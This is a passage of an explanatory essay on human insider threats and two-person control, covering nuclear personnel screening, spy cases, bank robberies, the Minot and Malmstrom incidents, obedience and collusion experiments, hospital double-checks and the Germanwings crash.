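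In January 1990, according to the official account, a fire-control technician from the submarine Michigan shot and killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and claimed that someone had murdered him too. The Navy found that he was known to drink heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, but that none of this had reached his superiors.

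Abrams reports that all four men had been certified and that recent reviews had found nothing disqualifying. He treats Bangor as a striking illustration of how hard it is to assure stability, even with well-developed screening. That seems fair, though four cases that drew public attention because they happened close together can't provide a failure rate. None of the four men used a nuclear weapon. Abrams worried less about one man running amok at the controls than about the slow damage that drugs, drink and mental illness do to people's work.

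### Spies who passed the checks

Compromised insiders have a reason to look reliable, which makes them harder to find than people who drink heavily. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who served on a missile submarine, held a PRP certification. He led a ring that sold American secrets to the Soviet Union starting in 1968. Abrams observes that the program neither predicted nor detected his spying.

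Intelligence agencies have tried to detect lies during screening with the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The assumption is that lying produces a bodily reaction that a trained examiner can tell apart from ordinary nerves. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The KGB advised him to do little more than sleep well and relax.

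Ames drank heavily, and in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a government salary. A colleague reported his new wealth that year, but the CIA was slow to pursue it, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. By then the Soviet authorities had executed about ten of the agents he had betrayed. A modern financial check might have flagged the money, but someone would still have had to doubt his story that it came from his wife's family.

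Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979. The bureau never gave him a polygraph test in his 25 years there. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 that he suspected Hanssen, but the bureau took no action. Investigators identified Hanssen only after buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer, and arrested him in 2001.

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test, but one might not have exposed him, since Ames passed twice. Testing everybody also has a drawback that can't be seen from these two cases.

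### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 2003 a committee of the U.S. National Research Council, which advises the government on science, worked out this cost in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and gave all of them a polygraph test that was probably more accurate than real screening. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. The committee calculated what would happen at two settings:

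| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of the innocent. In an agency with ten spies and 9,990 innocent employees, that puts 1,606 people under suspicion, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are innocent. The cautious setting clears nearly all of the innocent, but it also clears eight of the ten spies, who can then cite the result in their favor.

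The trouble comes mostly from the rarity of spies. The chance that someone who fails is really a spy is

(spies × detection rate) ÷ (spies × detection rate + innocent people × false-alarm rate)

In an agency with 10 spies and 9,990 innocent people, the test would catch eight spies and wrongly fail about 1,598 innocent people, so only about 0.5 percent of those who failed would be spies. If investigators had already narrowed the field to 20 suspects, 10 of them guilty, the same test would catch eight spies and wrongly fail one or two innocent people, so more than 80 percent of those who failed would be guilty. For even half of the people flagged in the agency-wide test to be spies, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08 percent, some 200 times lower than the 16 percent in this example.

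Retesting helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If the two tests' errors were independent, retesting the 1,606 people who failed would leave about six spies and 256 innocent people. But someone who failed because questions about treason make him anxious will probably be anxious again, and a spy who has learned to relax will probably relax again.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for employee screening. Supporters answer that the test also deters people from spying and prompts confessions, and the committee accepted that it might do both. Both benefits depend on employees believing that the machine can detect lies, whether or not it can, and they may stop believing this once they hear about Ames.

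The same calculation explains why the PRP does better against drug and alcohol problems than against espionage. If 450 people in 10,000 have a disqualifying problem, which is close to the yearly removal rate in the early 1980s, nearly one in five of the people flagged by a test with the polygraph's error rates would have such a problem. Urine tests make far fewer errors than the polygraph. Automated record checks have the same problem as screening for spies, but on a larger scale, because most of the millions of people enrolled will never betray anyone, and many will at some point miss a payment or get into trouble with the police.

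### Predicting who will be deceived or persuaded

The PRP's criteria cover signs of bribery, coercion and hostile conviction. None measures how easily a forged order would fool someone, or whether a patient acquaintance could argue them out of following a rule. The closest criteria are past security violations and misuse of computer systems, but a person who avoids both can still believe a convincing lie.

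It is unclear whether anyone could write a better list. To validate a test for persuadability, researchers would need many insiders who had been persuaded and records of what they were like beforehand, but known cases are few and vary widely. A test would also have to find a fixed trait, and whether someone is deceived depends heavily on the message and the moment. The technician who mails a virus sample on instructions forged in her director's name might have spotted the same forgery on a quieter day. Early screening misses many cases even of mental illness, which often has a history. Abrams quotes a 1963 study which found that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no psychiatric disturbance when they were first assigned to sensitive duties.

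Some of the qualities that the program rewards could even make people easier to deceive. A conscientious officer who respects authority and likes the job is likely to carry out a genuine order, and may carry out a forged one for the same reasons. Harold Hering lost his career for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Poor attitude was the stated reason for about one removal in seven between 1975 and 1990, but the published totals don't separate people who were lazy from people who asked awkward questions. The idea that these qualities make people easier to deceive is only a suspicion, because no public study has compared certified personnel with anyone else on this.

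Observing people after certification is more likely to catch a compromised insider than screening them in advance, because it doesn't require predicting what they will do. Someone who is adopting a new belief may argue about it with friends, and someone who has been deceived doesn't hide what they are doing. Colleagues can help only if they aren't involved themselves, as many were at Malmstrom Air Force Base, where certified launch officers cheated together on their proficiency tests.

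## Insiders who failed together, 1983 to 2014

Colleagues who could have stopped an insider have failed to because someone was threatening them too, because they were part of the plot, or because nobody was really checking. Each kind of failure undermines the two people's independence in a different way.

### Both keyholders under threat

Soon after 6:30 on the morning of 26 November 1983, six armed, masked men entered a warehouse near Heathrow Airport that belonged to the security company Brink's-Mat. The vault held about £26 million in gold, and opening it required two guards, who each had keys and part of the combination. According to Pedersen, the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened to kill them until they gave in. The gang left with three tons of gold in 76 boxes and two boxes of diamonds.

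The robbers knew which two people to threaten because another employee had told them. He also gave them a key to the front door and details of the alarm system, and he posed as a victim during the robbery. Splitting the combination stopped him from opening the vault and stealing the gold alone, but it didn't stop him from helping the gang.

In December 2004, a gang in Belfast coerced both keyholders of a Northern Bank vault by taking their relatives hostage. On the night of Sunday 19 December, three men came to the home of Chris Ward, a bank official. Two stayed to hold his family while the third drove him to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, in County Down. Other gang members had already taken over that house by impersonating police officers, and they took McMullan's wife away. On Monday, Ward and McMullan went to work with their vault keys. After their colleagues left at six,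 they let the gang in, and it removed £26.5 million over the next two hours.

Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly and claimed his family's kidnapping was staged. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in October 2008. Bunn and Sagan treat both men as victims of coercion, which is consistent with the verdict. Investigators had years to study whether Ward was a victim or an accomplice, but the colleagues who worked beside him that Monday had only one day and no reason to ask that question.

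Requiring two people reduces the risk much less when an attacker is likely to succeed with each of them. If threatening someone's family worked four times in five (an illustrative figure), an attacker who threatened both keyholders' families would succeed 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if he needed only one keyholder. The true rate is unknown, but Bunn and Sagan cite a review of major crimes which found that such coercion often succeeds.

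Two-person control still made both robberies harder. The Belfast gang needed enough people to control two households overnight, and every extra hostage and accomplice increased the risk of discovery. That may have deterred smaller gangs. But if the Belfast vault had required a third keyholder, the gang might simply have taken a third family hostage. A time lock that no employee could open in the evening would probably have been more effective, as would requiring approval from someone in another city whom the gang couldn't reach.

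### Indira Gandhi's bodyguards

In June 1984 Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists occupying the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest site in Sikhism. She and her family received death threats, and her security service posted extra guards at her residence. H. D. Pillai, the head of her personal security, said afterwards that the new arrangements were meant to stop an attack from outside, and that his service had not foreseen one from within the house.

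Other officials suggested moving Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot her dead. Beant Singh was a long-serving bodyguard and her favorite, and Satwant Singh had joined the team recently.

Each guard carried a weapon and could have killed her alone, so this was not two-person control in the strict sense. The second guard could protect her only by stopping the first, but the two had conspired, and he joined in instead. Even before they conspired, the attack on the temple was a common cause of failure, because it gave both men the same grievance at the same time. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, note that Beant Singh had been loyal for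 years, until weeks before the assassination. An earlier background check would have found nothing.

Indira Gandhi's objection to removing her Sikh guards was reasonable, and her assassination does not show that Sikh guards in general were a danger to her. Pairing each Sikh guard with a colleague of another faith might have reduced the risk without removing anyone, because the attack on the Golden Temple was less likely to turn both guards in such a pair against her. This would have worked only if the guards could not choose their own partners. By most accounts, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh had rearranged their duties that morning to be together.

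### The uranium plot of 1998

In December 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had foiled a theft by a group of insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities. They had tried to take 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan trace the public evidence to the FSB's statement, a later interview with the official in charge of nuclear accounting, and a conversation Matthew Bunn had with a ministry official in 2000. Of these sources, only the ministry official identified the material.

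The plot shows that insiders at a nuclear weapons site have been willing to conspire, which the bank and warehouse cases can't show. It is much weaker evidence about two-person control, because Bunn and Sagan don't say how many people took part or whether the plan would have got past a two-person rule. They also don't say how the FSB found out. If a colleague refused to join and reported the conspirators, then the reporting of improper approaches worked. If the FSB was already watching the group, the case is little evidence about whether colleagues report each other.

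### Skipped checks at Minot

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota went to a storage bunker to collect 12 cruise missiles, which a B-52 bomber was to carry to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. The missiles hung in two racks of six, called pylons, and all 12 should have contained dummy warheads. Planners had substituted one pylon for another, but the storage area's working document did not show the change. The airmen took a pylon whose six missiles still had live nuclear warheads.

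The Air Force's investigation found that airmen then skipped or cut short a series of checks:

1. The crew in the bunker should have examined every missile to see what kind of warhead it contained, but did not do so for the armed pylon.
2. The crew that towed the pylons to the aircraft should have verified the contents before moving them, and did not.
3. The munitions control center should have looked up the pylon in its records when the convoy called in, and did not.
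4. Before takeoff, the bomber's radar navigator should have inspected both pylons. He looked only at the one under the right wing, which held the dummies.

The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day. It was parked there for about nine hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads. By then about 36 hours had passed since the airmen entered the bunker, and nobody at Minot had reported anything missing.

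The four checks were not independent, because everyone expected dummies and every crew could assume that an earlier one had looked. If the checks had been independent and each had missed a live warhead one time in 100, all four would have missed it once in 100 million. Investigators found that standards for handling weapons had declined at the base and that airmen had replaced the official schedule with an informal one. The Air Force relieved four commanders and withdrew the PRP certification of dozens of airmen.

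The Minot incident shows that a thief might not have needed an accomplice. It can't show whether the same crews would have noticed a thief who behaved oddly, because nobody there was trying to steal or misuse a warhead. The ground crew at Barksdale also expected dummies, but they found the warheads because they looked.

### Exam answers at Malmstrom

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, by contrast, many of the people involved knew something was wrong. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that investigators looking into illegal drug use had found that a launch officer texted exam answers to others. The Air Force implicated 34 officers at first and 92 by the end of the month, nearly half of the base's launch officers. On 27 March it announced a final count of 100 implicated officers, nine of whom investigators had cleared. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile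 wing resigned.

The monthly exams covered launch procedures and the handling of codes. The pass mark was 90 percent, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said officers felt they needed perfect scores because commanders used the results to decide promotions. When the Air Force retested its launch crews, about 95 percent passed, so most of the officers who cheated could probably have passed honestly.

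The failure to report the cheating is more troubling than the cheating itself. Some officers who had not cheated knew about it and did nothing effective to stop or report it. All of them served under the PRP and had a duty to report one another for such things, yet it was an unrelated drug investigation that exposed the cheating. Reporting the cheating would have damaged friends' careers and perhaps the reporting officer's own, and commanders were rewarding the high scores.

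The officers' silence about the cheating does not show that they would have kept quiet about a bribe or a plan to misuse a missile. They may have seen the exams as a bureaucratic nuisance, and people will often tolerate a colleague's small dishonesty but not treason. However, the cheating gave about 90 officers the same secret to hide. An outsider who learned of it could have tried to blackmail many of them, including both members of a launch crew.

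### Counting conspiracies

Bunn and Sagan's figures for insider conspiracies (about 10 percent) and for thefts by guards (41 percent) come from *Insider Crime*, a RAND study by Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues (1990). It examined 62 crimes by employees against their employers, chosen because they had something in common with a possible crime at a nuclear site. The 10 percent figure therefore represents only about six conspiracies.

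Both percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. They started with 97 incidents and dropped 22, mainly because public information was too sparse or the crime was unsolved. They lost another 13 when employers would not cooperate. Most refusals came from banks and armored-car companies, and banks are among the organizations most likely to use two-person control. The unsolved crimes may include conspiracies whose members kept quiet. Hoffman and colleagues warn that their sample is selective and can't support predictions, and that no organization in it had security equal to a nuclear facility's.

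The finding about methods may be more useful than the percentages. Most of the crimes did not need sophisticated planning, because the insiders exploited existing weaknesses. In many cases the security routines looked adequate on paper, but staff did not follow them properly. At Minot, too, staff would have found the warheads if they had done the required checks.

People who run nuclear security tend to worry more about lone insiders than about groups. For *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, Bunn and Harrell (2014) surveyed 21 experts from 18 countries in 2012. Most of the experts managed security at a nuclear site or worked for a national regulator, and only a few rated a group of insiders as at least "somewhat credible", the second-highest of four ratings.

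The experts had some reason for this view. An insider who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported, which a lone thief avoids. But dozens of certified officers knew of the cheating at Malmstrom, which came to light after the survey, and did not report it. Bunn and Sagan add that many nuclear security systems are designed to stop only one insider. Planners who assume that insiders will not work together have little reason to test what happens when two do.

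### Whether more guards help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In response, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can backfire. His first worry was that a single fault could defeat the whole system, which Ghaffarzadegan illustrates with an aircraft. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its engines than a plane with two, but it has more engines that could catch fire and destroy it. Similarly, each new guard is another person who might use his access to help an attacker, as Gandhi's bodyguards did.

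Psychology experiments have measured Sagan's second effect, in which people in a group leave the work to each other. Something similar happened in 2012 at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences and hammered on the wall of a building that stored bomb-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan report that the guards inside heard the hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work that nobody had told them about.

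Sagan illustrated this effect with a model in which a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn replied that the result depends on that assumption. If each added guard instead makes the others 15 percent less effective than they were, the outcome is very different. Suppose the force succeeds when at least one guard does his job, and the guards succeed or fail independently. With *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e*, the force succeeds with probability

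1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The two assumptions then give these results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each becomes 15% less effective per added guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn thought this implausible, because many facilities use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't find that everyone stops working. Under the alternative assumption, extra guards soon stop helping but do little damage. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. A second guard improves security under both assumptions, so even Sagan's model gives no reason to abandon a two-person rule.

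Extra staff can also make two-person control possible, because a small guard force may not have enough people to put two on every critical task. Bunn noted that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-man rule.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation gives some support to Sagan's first worry. As managers hired more guards, more infiltrators got in, security fell, and managers responded by hiring again. But the model keeps supervisory capacity fixed as the number of guards grows, so it mostly shows the danger of hiring guards without adding supervision. Overconfidence, Sagan's third worry, left the simulated system more exposed to infiltrators but did not reduce security by itself.

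Bunn proposed using data from mock attacks, in which guards defend a facility against a team playing terrorists, to settle the question. But the people being tested can corrupt the data. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that Wackenhut, the company guarding Y-12, had cheated in these exercises. Bunn and Sagan describe managers telling guards about the attack plans in advance and putting the best guards on duty.

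Real cases give a biased picture too, because successful deterrence rarely leaves a record. A clerk who decides against robbing a vault because he would need a colleague's key will never appear in a database, so failures like Northern Bank and Minot are overrepresented. The 1998 plot is an exception, and it became public because the FSB wanted credit for stopping it.

This bias can make a good safeguard look bad. Bunn and Sagan cite a Sandia study of major heists in which insider conspiracies were more common than lone insiders. Suppose that 100 lone insiders and five pairs try to rob vaults protected by two-person control, and that the rule stops 99 of the lone insiders and none of the pairs. Conspiracies would account for five of the six successful robberies, or 83 percent, although the rule had stopped 94 percent of all attempts.

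The missing records don't prove that two-person control works, either, since a vault may be untouched because nobody tried to rob it. To estimate how often a second person steps in, researchers need a setting where they can count the successes as well as the failures.

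## Experiments on whether a second person helps, 1963 to 2021

Researchers in laboratories and on hospital wards can record every case, including those in which the second person did the right thing. A second person may refuse to take part, notice a wrong step or report it to someone who can act, but may also reassure a colleague who has doubts or make both feel only half to blame.

### Obedience with and without company

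In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told volunteers they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter ordered each volunteer to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers (Milgram, 1963). The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram measured obedience by the highest shock a volunteer gave before refusing to continue. In the best-known version, the learner pounded on the wall and then fell silent, yet 65 percent of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*.

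In two of the many variants of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant worked with others. In one, the participant shared the teacher's job with two actors. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the participant to continue alone. Only 4 of 40 participants went on to the highest voltage. In the other variant, an actor pressed the switches while the participant read out the word test, and 37 of 40 participants went along to the highest voltage.

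The two refusers were following a script, so the first result shows the effect of a refusal but not how often a real colleague would refuse. In the best-known version, about 35 percent of participants refused unprompted and 65 percent went to the end. If an act had required two such people, and they had decided separately, both would have gone to the end about 42 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Under two-person control, one refusal is enough to stop the act, whether or not it influences the other person. That influence matters more when a superior can replace whoever refuses, because the replacement may know that the previous person refused.

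The second result suggests a risk in dividing an act among several people, because each may feel that somebody else is responsible. The *p*² calculation leaves this out. The result does not test a two-key lock, since the participants who read out words did not hold a veto.

Obedience also varied with other changes to the setting. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* lists 47.5 percent obedience in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, away from Yale, and 40 percent when the teacher and learner were in the same room. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, none of the 20 participants continued to the highest shock.

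The writer Gina Perry later interviewed people connected with the experiments and searched the Yale archives. Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014) reports her conclusion that Milgram had not really proved anything. She objected, among other things, that many participants had doubted the shocks were real. If the doubters were more willing to continue, Milgram's figures overstate how many people would hurt a stranger on command. The gap between 65 percent and 10 percent is harder to dismiss, because participants in both versions had grounds for suspicion. However, an actor who refused in distress may have made the shocks seem more real. A 2014 reanalysis of 21 conditions and 740 participants, co-written by Perry, found that group pressure to disobey was one of the factors that reduced obedience.

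A replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, published in 2009, found weaker evidence that a peer's refusal helps. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts to spare his participants, and 70 percent were ready to continue. In a second version, participants first watched an actor refuse at 90 volts, and 63 percent were still ready to continue. That version had only 30 participants, so the small difference could easily be chance. Burger also used one refuser where Milgram used two, and his refuser stopped before the learner had demanded to be let out, when a single objection may look like one person's squeamishness.

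Milgram's experiments measured refusal, but an institution also needs people to report what they were asked to do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured both among 149 students in Amsterdam, in a study published in 2012. An experimenter asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for a study that he had described as harmful. Forms for reporting him to a research ethics committee were in the room. About 77 percent of the students complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to other students and asked what they would do, nearly two-thirds said they would report him, and fewer than 4 percent said they would comply. An institution that asks its staff whether they would report will therefore probably overestimate its reporting rate.

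### Two officials and one bribe

Companies and governments often require two people to approve a payment or a contract, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Anti-corruption bodies widely recommend it. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no theory or evidence behind the recommendation and tested the principle on 192 participants in Munich.

In Schikora's game, a participant playing a firm could send an official up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the transfer could then do the firm a favor or keep the points and do nothing. The favor gave the firm 16 points and took 4 from the official and 24 from the public. The public was four other participants or, in two sessions, a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

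In some sessions, two officials had to agree on a choice. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed after that, the honest option took effect.

With one official, the firm got its favor in 25 percent of the possible transactions. If two officials had decided independently, each at that same rate, the figure would have fallen to about 6 percent. Instead it rose to 47 percent when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and to 42 percent when they had to split the bribe. Schikora analyzed the messages and found that arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

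Part of this rise came from officials who were better at keeping a corrupt bargain, rather than from honest people whom a colleague had led astray. A lone official can fail to deliver the favor by refusing the bribe or by taking it and cheating the firm. Over ten rounds, keeping the bargain earns more than cheating, and two people who talk are more likely to realize this. For a bank this makes little difference, because the vault stays shut whether a guard refuses a thief's money or takes it and does nothing.

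In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption in groups than among individuals, in both China and Germany. The groups, whether of bribers or officials, had three members. The only exception was German women, who behaved less corruptly in groups than alone. The published dataset, Li, Bühren and Frank's *Converted data* (2015), covers 504 students.

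In both experiments the group members could talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether this was what undid the rule. Two officials each had to accept a bribe for it to work, and in half of the experiment they could first chat for 30 seconds. Chatting barely changed how often an individual official accepted, which was 50 percent without it and 52 percent with it. It changed how often the two made the same choice:

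| Officials' decisions on a bribe | No chat | 30-second chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 25% | 41% |
| Only one accepts | 50% | 21% |
| Both refuse | 25% | 38% |

Without the chat, each official accepted the bribe half the time and both accepted 25 percent of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, both accepted 41 percent of the time, compared with the 27 percent expected from independent decisions. When one official accepted, the other did too nearly 80 percent of the time. The chat also produced more pairs who both refused, but this didn't benefit the public because one refusal was enough to block the bribe.

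This is the clearest experimental example of independence breaking down, but the evidence is weak. Horten's work was a student seminar paper, and its 177 participants played for snacks. Each participant made several of the decisions, so the 178 bribes were not 178 separate tests.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, report an experiment in which the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption because bribers became less certain of success. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would take. This suggests that some of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance, which a patient attacker can overcome by studying the people involved. The Brink's-Mat gang, for example, learned from an employee which two guards to threaten.

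### Partners who profit together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested whether two people would cheat together without the outside briber used in the bribery games. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two reported sixes paid each player six euros. If they differed, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the dice.

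Honest players would match in 16.7 percent of rounds on average. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent. People who played both roles alone reported them in 55 percent, so they also cheated heavily, but less than the pairs. Half of the B players reported a match in every round and made no attempt to look honest.

Weisel and Shalvi then changed B's pay. The rate of reported matches fell to 61 percent when B received one euro for any match, whatever the number, and to about 42 percent when B received one euro whether or not the numbers matched. Taking away B's gain from matching roughly halved the number of reported matches, though many B players still lied to earn money for a stranger. Changing A's pay in the same ways had nearly the same effect, even though only B could complete a match.

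Dishonest players also tended to have dishonest partners. In all five pairs where A reported a six every time, B reported a match every time. Only five B players did so in the other 15 pairs. Five pairs is a very small sample, but a British replication found a similar pattern. There, B always reported a match in five of the seven pairs where A always reported a six, and in seven of the other 33. Doubling the payments in the replication did not change the amount of cheating.

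Player B never saw A's die and so had little chance to catch a lie. The experiment tested only whether B would join in. The setup resembles a vault where the second keyholder gets a share of anything stolen and no one counts the money. Few institutions create such incentives on purpose, but they can do it by accident, as commanders at Malmstrom did when they rewarded perfect scores.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments from this line of research, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. Groups were more dishonest when more money was at stake and when no third party was harmed. They were less dishonest in field studies than in laboratories. Leib recommended in Scientific American that managers act on small deceptions early and forgive participants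 who come forward.

The pooled results need some caution because the 21 tasks ranged from die rolls to diners receiving too much change in a restaurant. Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of behavioral research, has argued that even the simple coin-flip studies in an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty differed too much to combine. The same objection applies to any single average across Leib and colleagues' tasks. It applies less to the finding that partners' behavior is correlated, because that correlation also appears within individual experiments.

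### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have had two nurses check a dose before one of them gives it to the patient, usually to catch honest mistakes. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

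Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for more than 90 percent of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the result, for example by announcing the dose and asking her to confirm it. These primed checks did not significantly reduce errors or how serious the errors could have been. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase.

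When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses who choose to ask for a check may care more about its result than nurses who need a second signature. More careful nurses may also ask for more checks, which would produce the same pattern even if the checks did nothing. Only 36 of the mandatory checks were independent, too few for the study to measure how well independent checking works.

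The nurses had understandable reasons for taking shortcuts. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. Drawing on observation and interviews in children's units, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes second checks as "performative at best" and attributes this to short staffing and familiar medicines. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been right for three shifts running. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an opioid simulation, the typical participant carried out one of the seven steps of a double-check.

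Earlier results were slightly better. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If the second nurse accounted for the whole difference, she prevented about three errors in ten and missed the rest. The earlier calculation for two insiders used a partner who misses one wrong step in ten, which would be very good by comparison. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

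*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of ways to improve the practice, recommends making the check independent by having the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's work. The same method would expose many forged instructions, such as the one sent to the laboratory technician, if her partner checked with the director before hearing her opinion.

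### From students and nurses to vetted staff

Few of the students in these experiments stood to lose more than pocket money. None faced prison, and the harm fell on a research budget, a charity or strangers in the same room. A missile officer asked to help steal a warhead faces far greater penalties and could cause far greater harm. Leib and colleagues found that groups lie less when others suffer, which suggests that the officer would behave better than the students. But they also found that younger groups and groups with more men lied more, which suggests the opposite, since military crews tend to be young and male. The laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often vetted staff would collude.

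The finding that people adjust to their partners is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in several kinds of task and fits what happened at Malmstrom, where all the officers had passed screening. High stakes might even strengthen this tendency, since two colleagues who have broken a serious rule together have more reason to protect each other.

Nurses are a closer comparison. They are trained and licensed, and a wrong dose can kill a child, yet their mandatory checks were almost never independent. Wrong doses are much more common than attempted thefts of nuclear material. If a nurse's attention fades after three shifts of finding nothing wrong, it may fade further for a technician who might find nothing wrong in an entire career. Nuclear units drill and inspect their crews more closely than most hospitals do, which should help, but the airmen at Minot still skipped their checks.

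Taken together, the experiments suggest that a second person is more likely to help if they gain nothing from the wrongful act and examine the original order before hearing a colleague's opinion. The power to stop the act by refusing also matters, but the bribery games show that a veto does little when the two can talk each other out of using it. However, partners who can't discuss a decision also can't warn each other. One way to reduce this problem is to have each person record a judgment before discussing it, and to require anyone who withdraws an objection to tell someone outside the pair.

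### Germanwings Flight 9525

European airlines began relying on a second person in the cockpit after the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, on 24 March 2015. The captain left the cockpit for a few minutes, leaving his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, alone. Lubitz locked the door, set the autopilot to descend and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and a pilot inside could override the emergency code that the crew used to get in.

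As far as investigators could tell, nobody had recruited or persuaded Lubitz, but a safeguard against a bribed or coerced pilot would have had to stop him too. Medical screening had not stopped him. He had a history of severe depression, and doctors had recently declared him unfit for work, but he hid this from the airline. Strict German rules on medical confidentiality discouraged the doctors from reporting it.

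Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency advised airlines to keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. U.S. airlines already did this, usually by having a flight attendant come in when one pilot left. Pedersen includes civil aviation among the industries that use two-person control, but a flight attendant would not meet the nuclear standard, because most can't tell whether a pilot has entered the wrong altitude. An attendant can, however, open the door for a pilot who is locked out, as Lubitz's captain was for much of the roughly ten-minute descent.

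The attendant might not have managed it if Lubitz had attacked first. Close to the ground, even a qualified colleague may have too little time to intervene. In 1982 a Japan Air Lines captain put engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo. The co-pilot and flight engineer fought to stop him, but the aircraft hit the water short of the runway and 24 of the 174 people on board died.

In 2016 the European agency relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the two-person rule in 2017, as did other German airlines. They argued that the rule did not make flights safer, and that swapping a pilot for an attendant kept the cockpit door open longer, which could help a hijacker. Critics also objected that airlines would have to trust many more people in the cockpit. European regulators put more weight on psychological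 assessment before hiring and on peer support programs for pilots.

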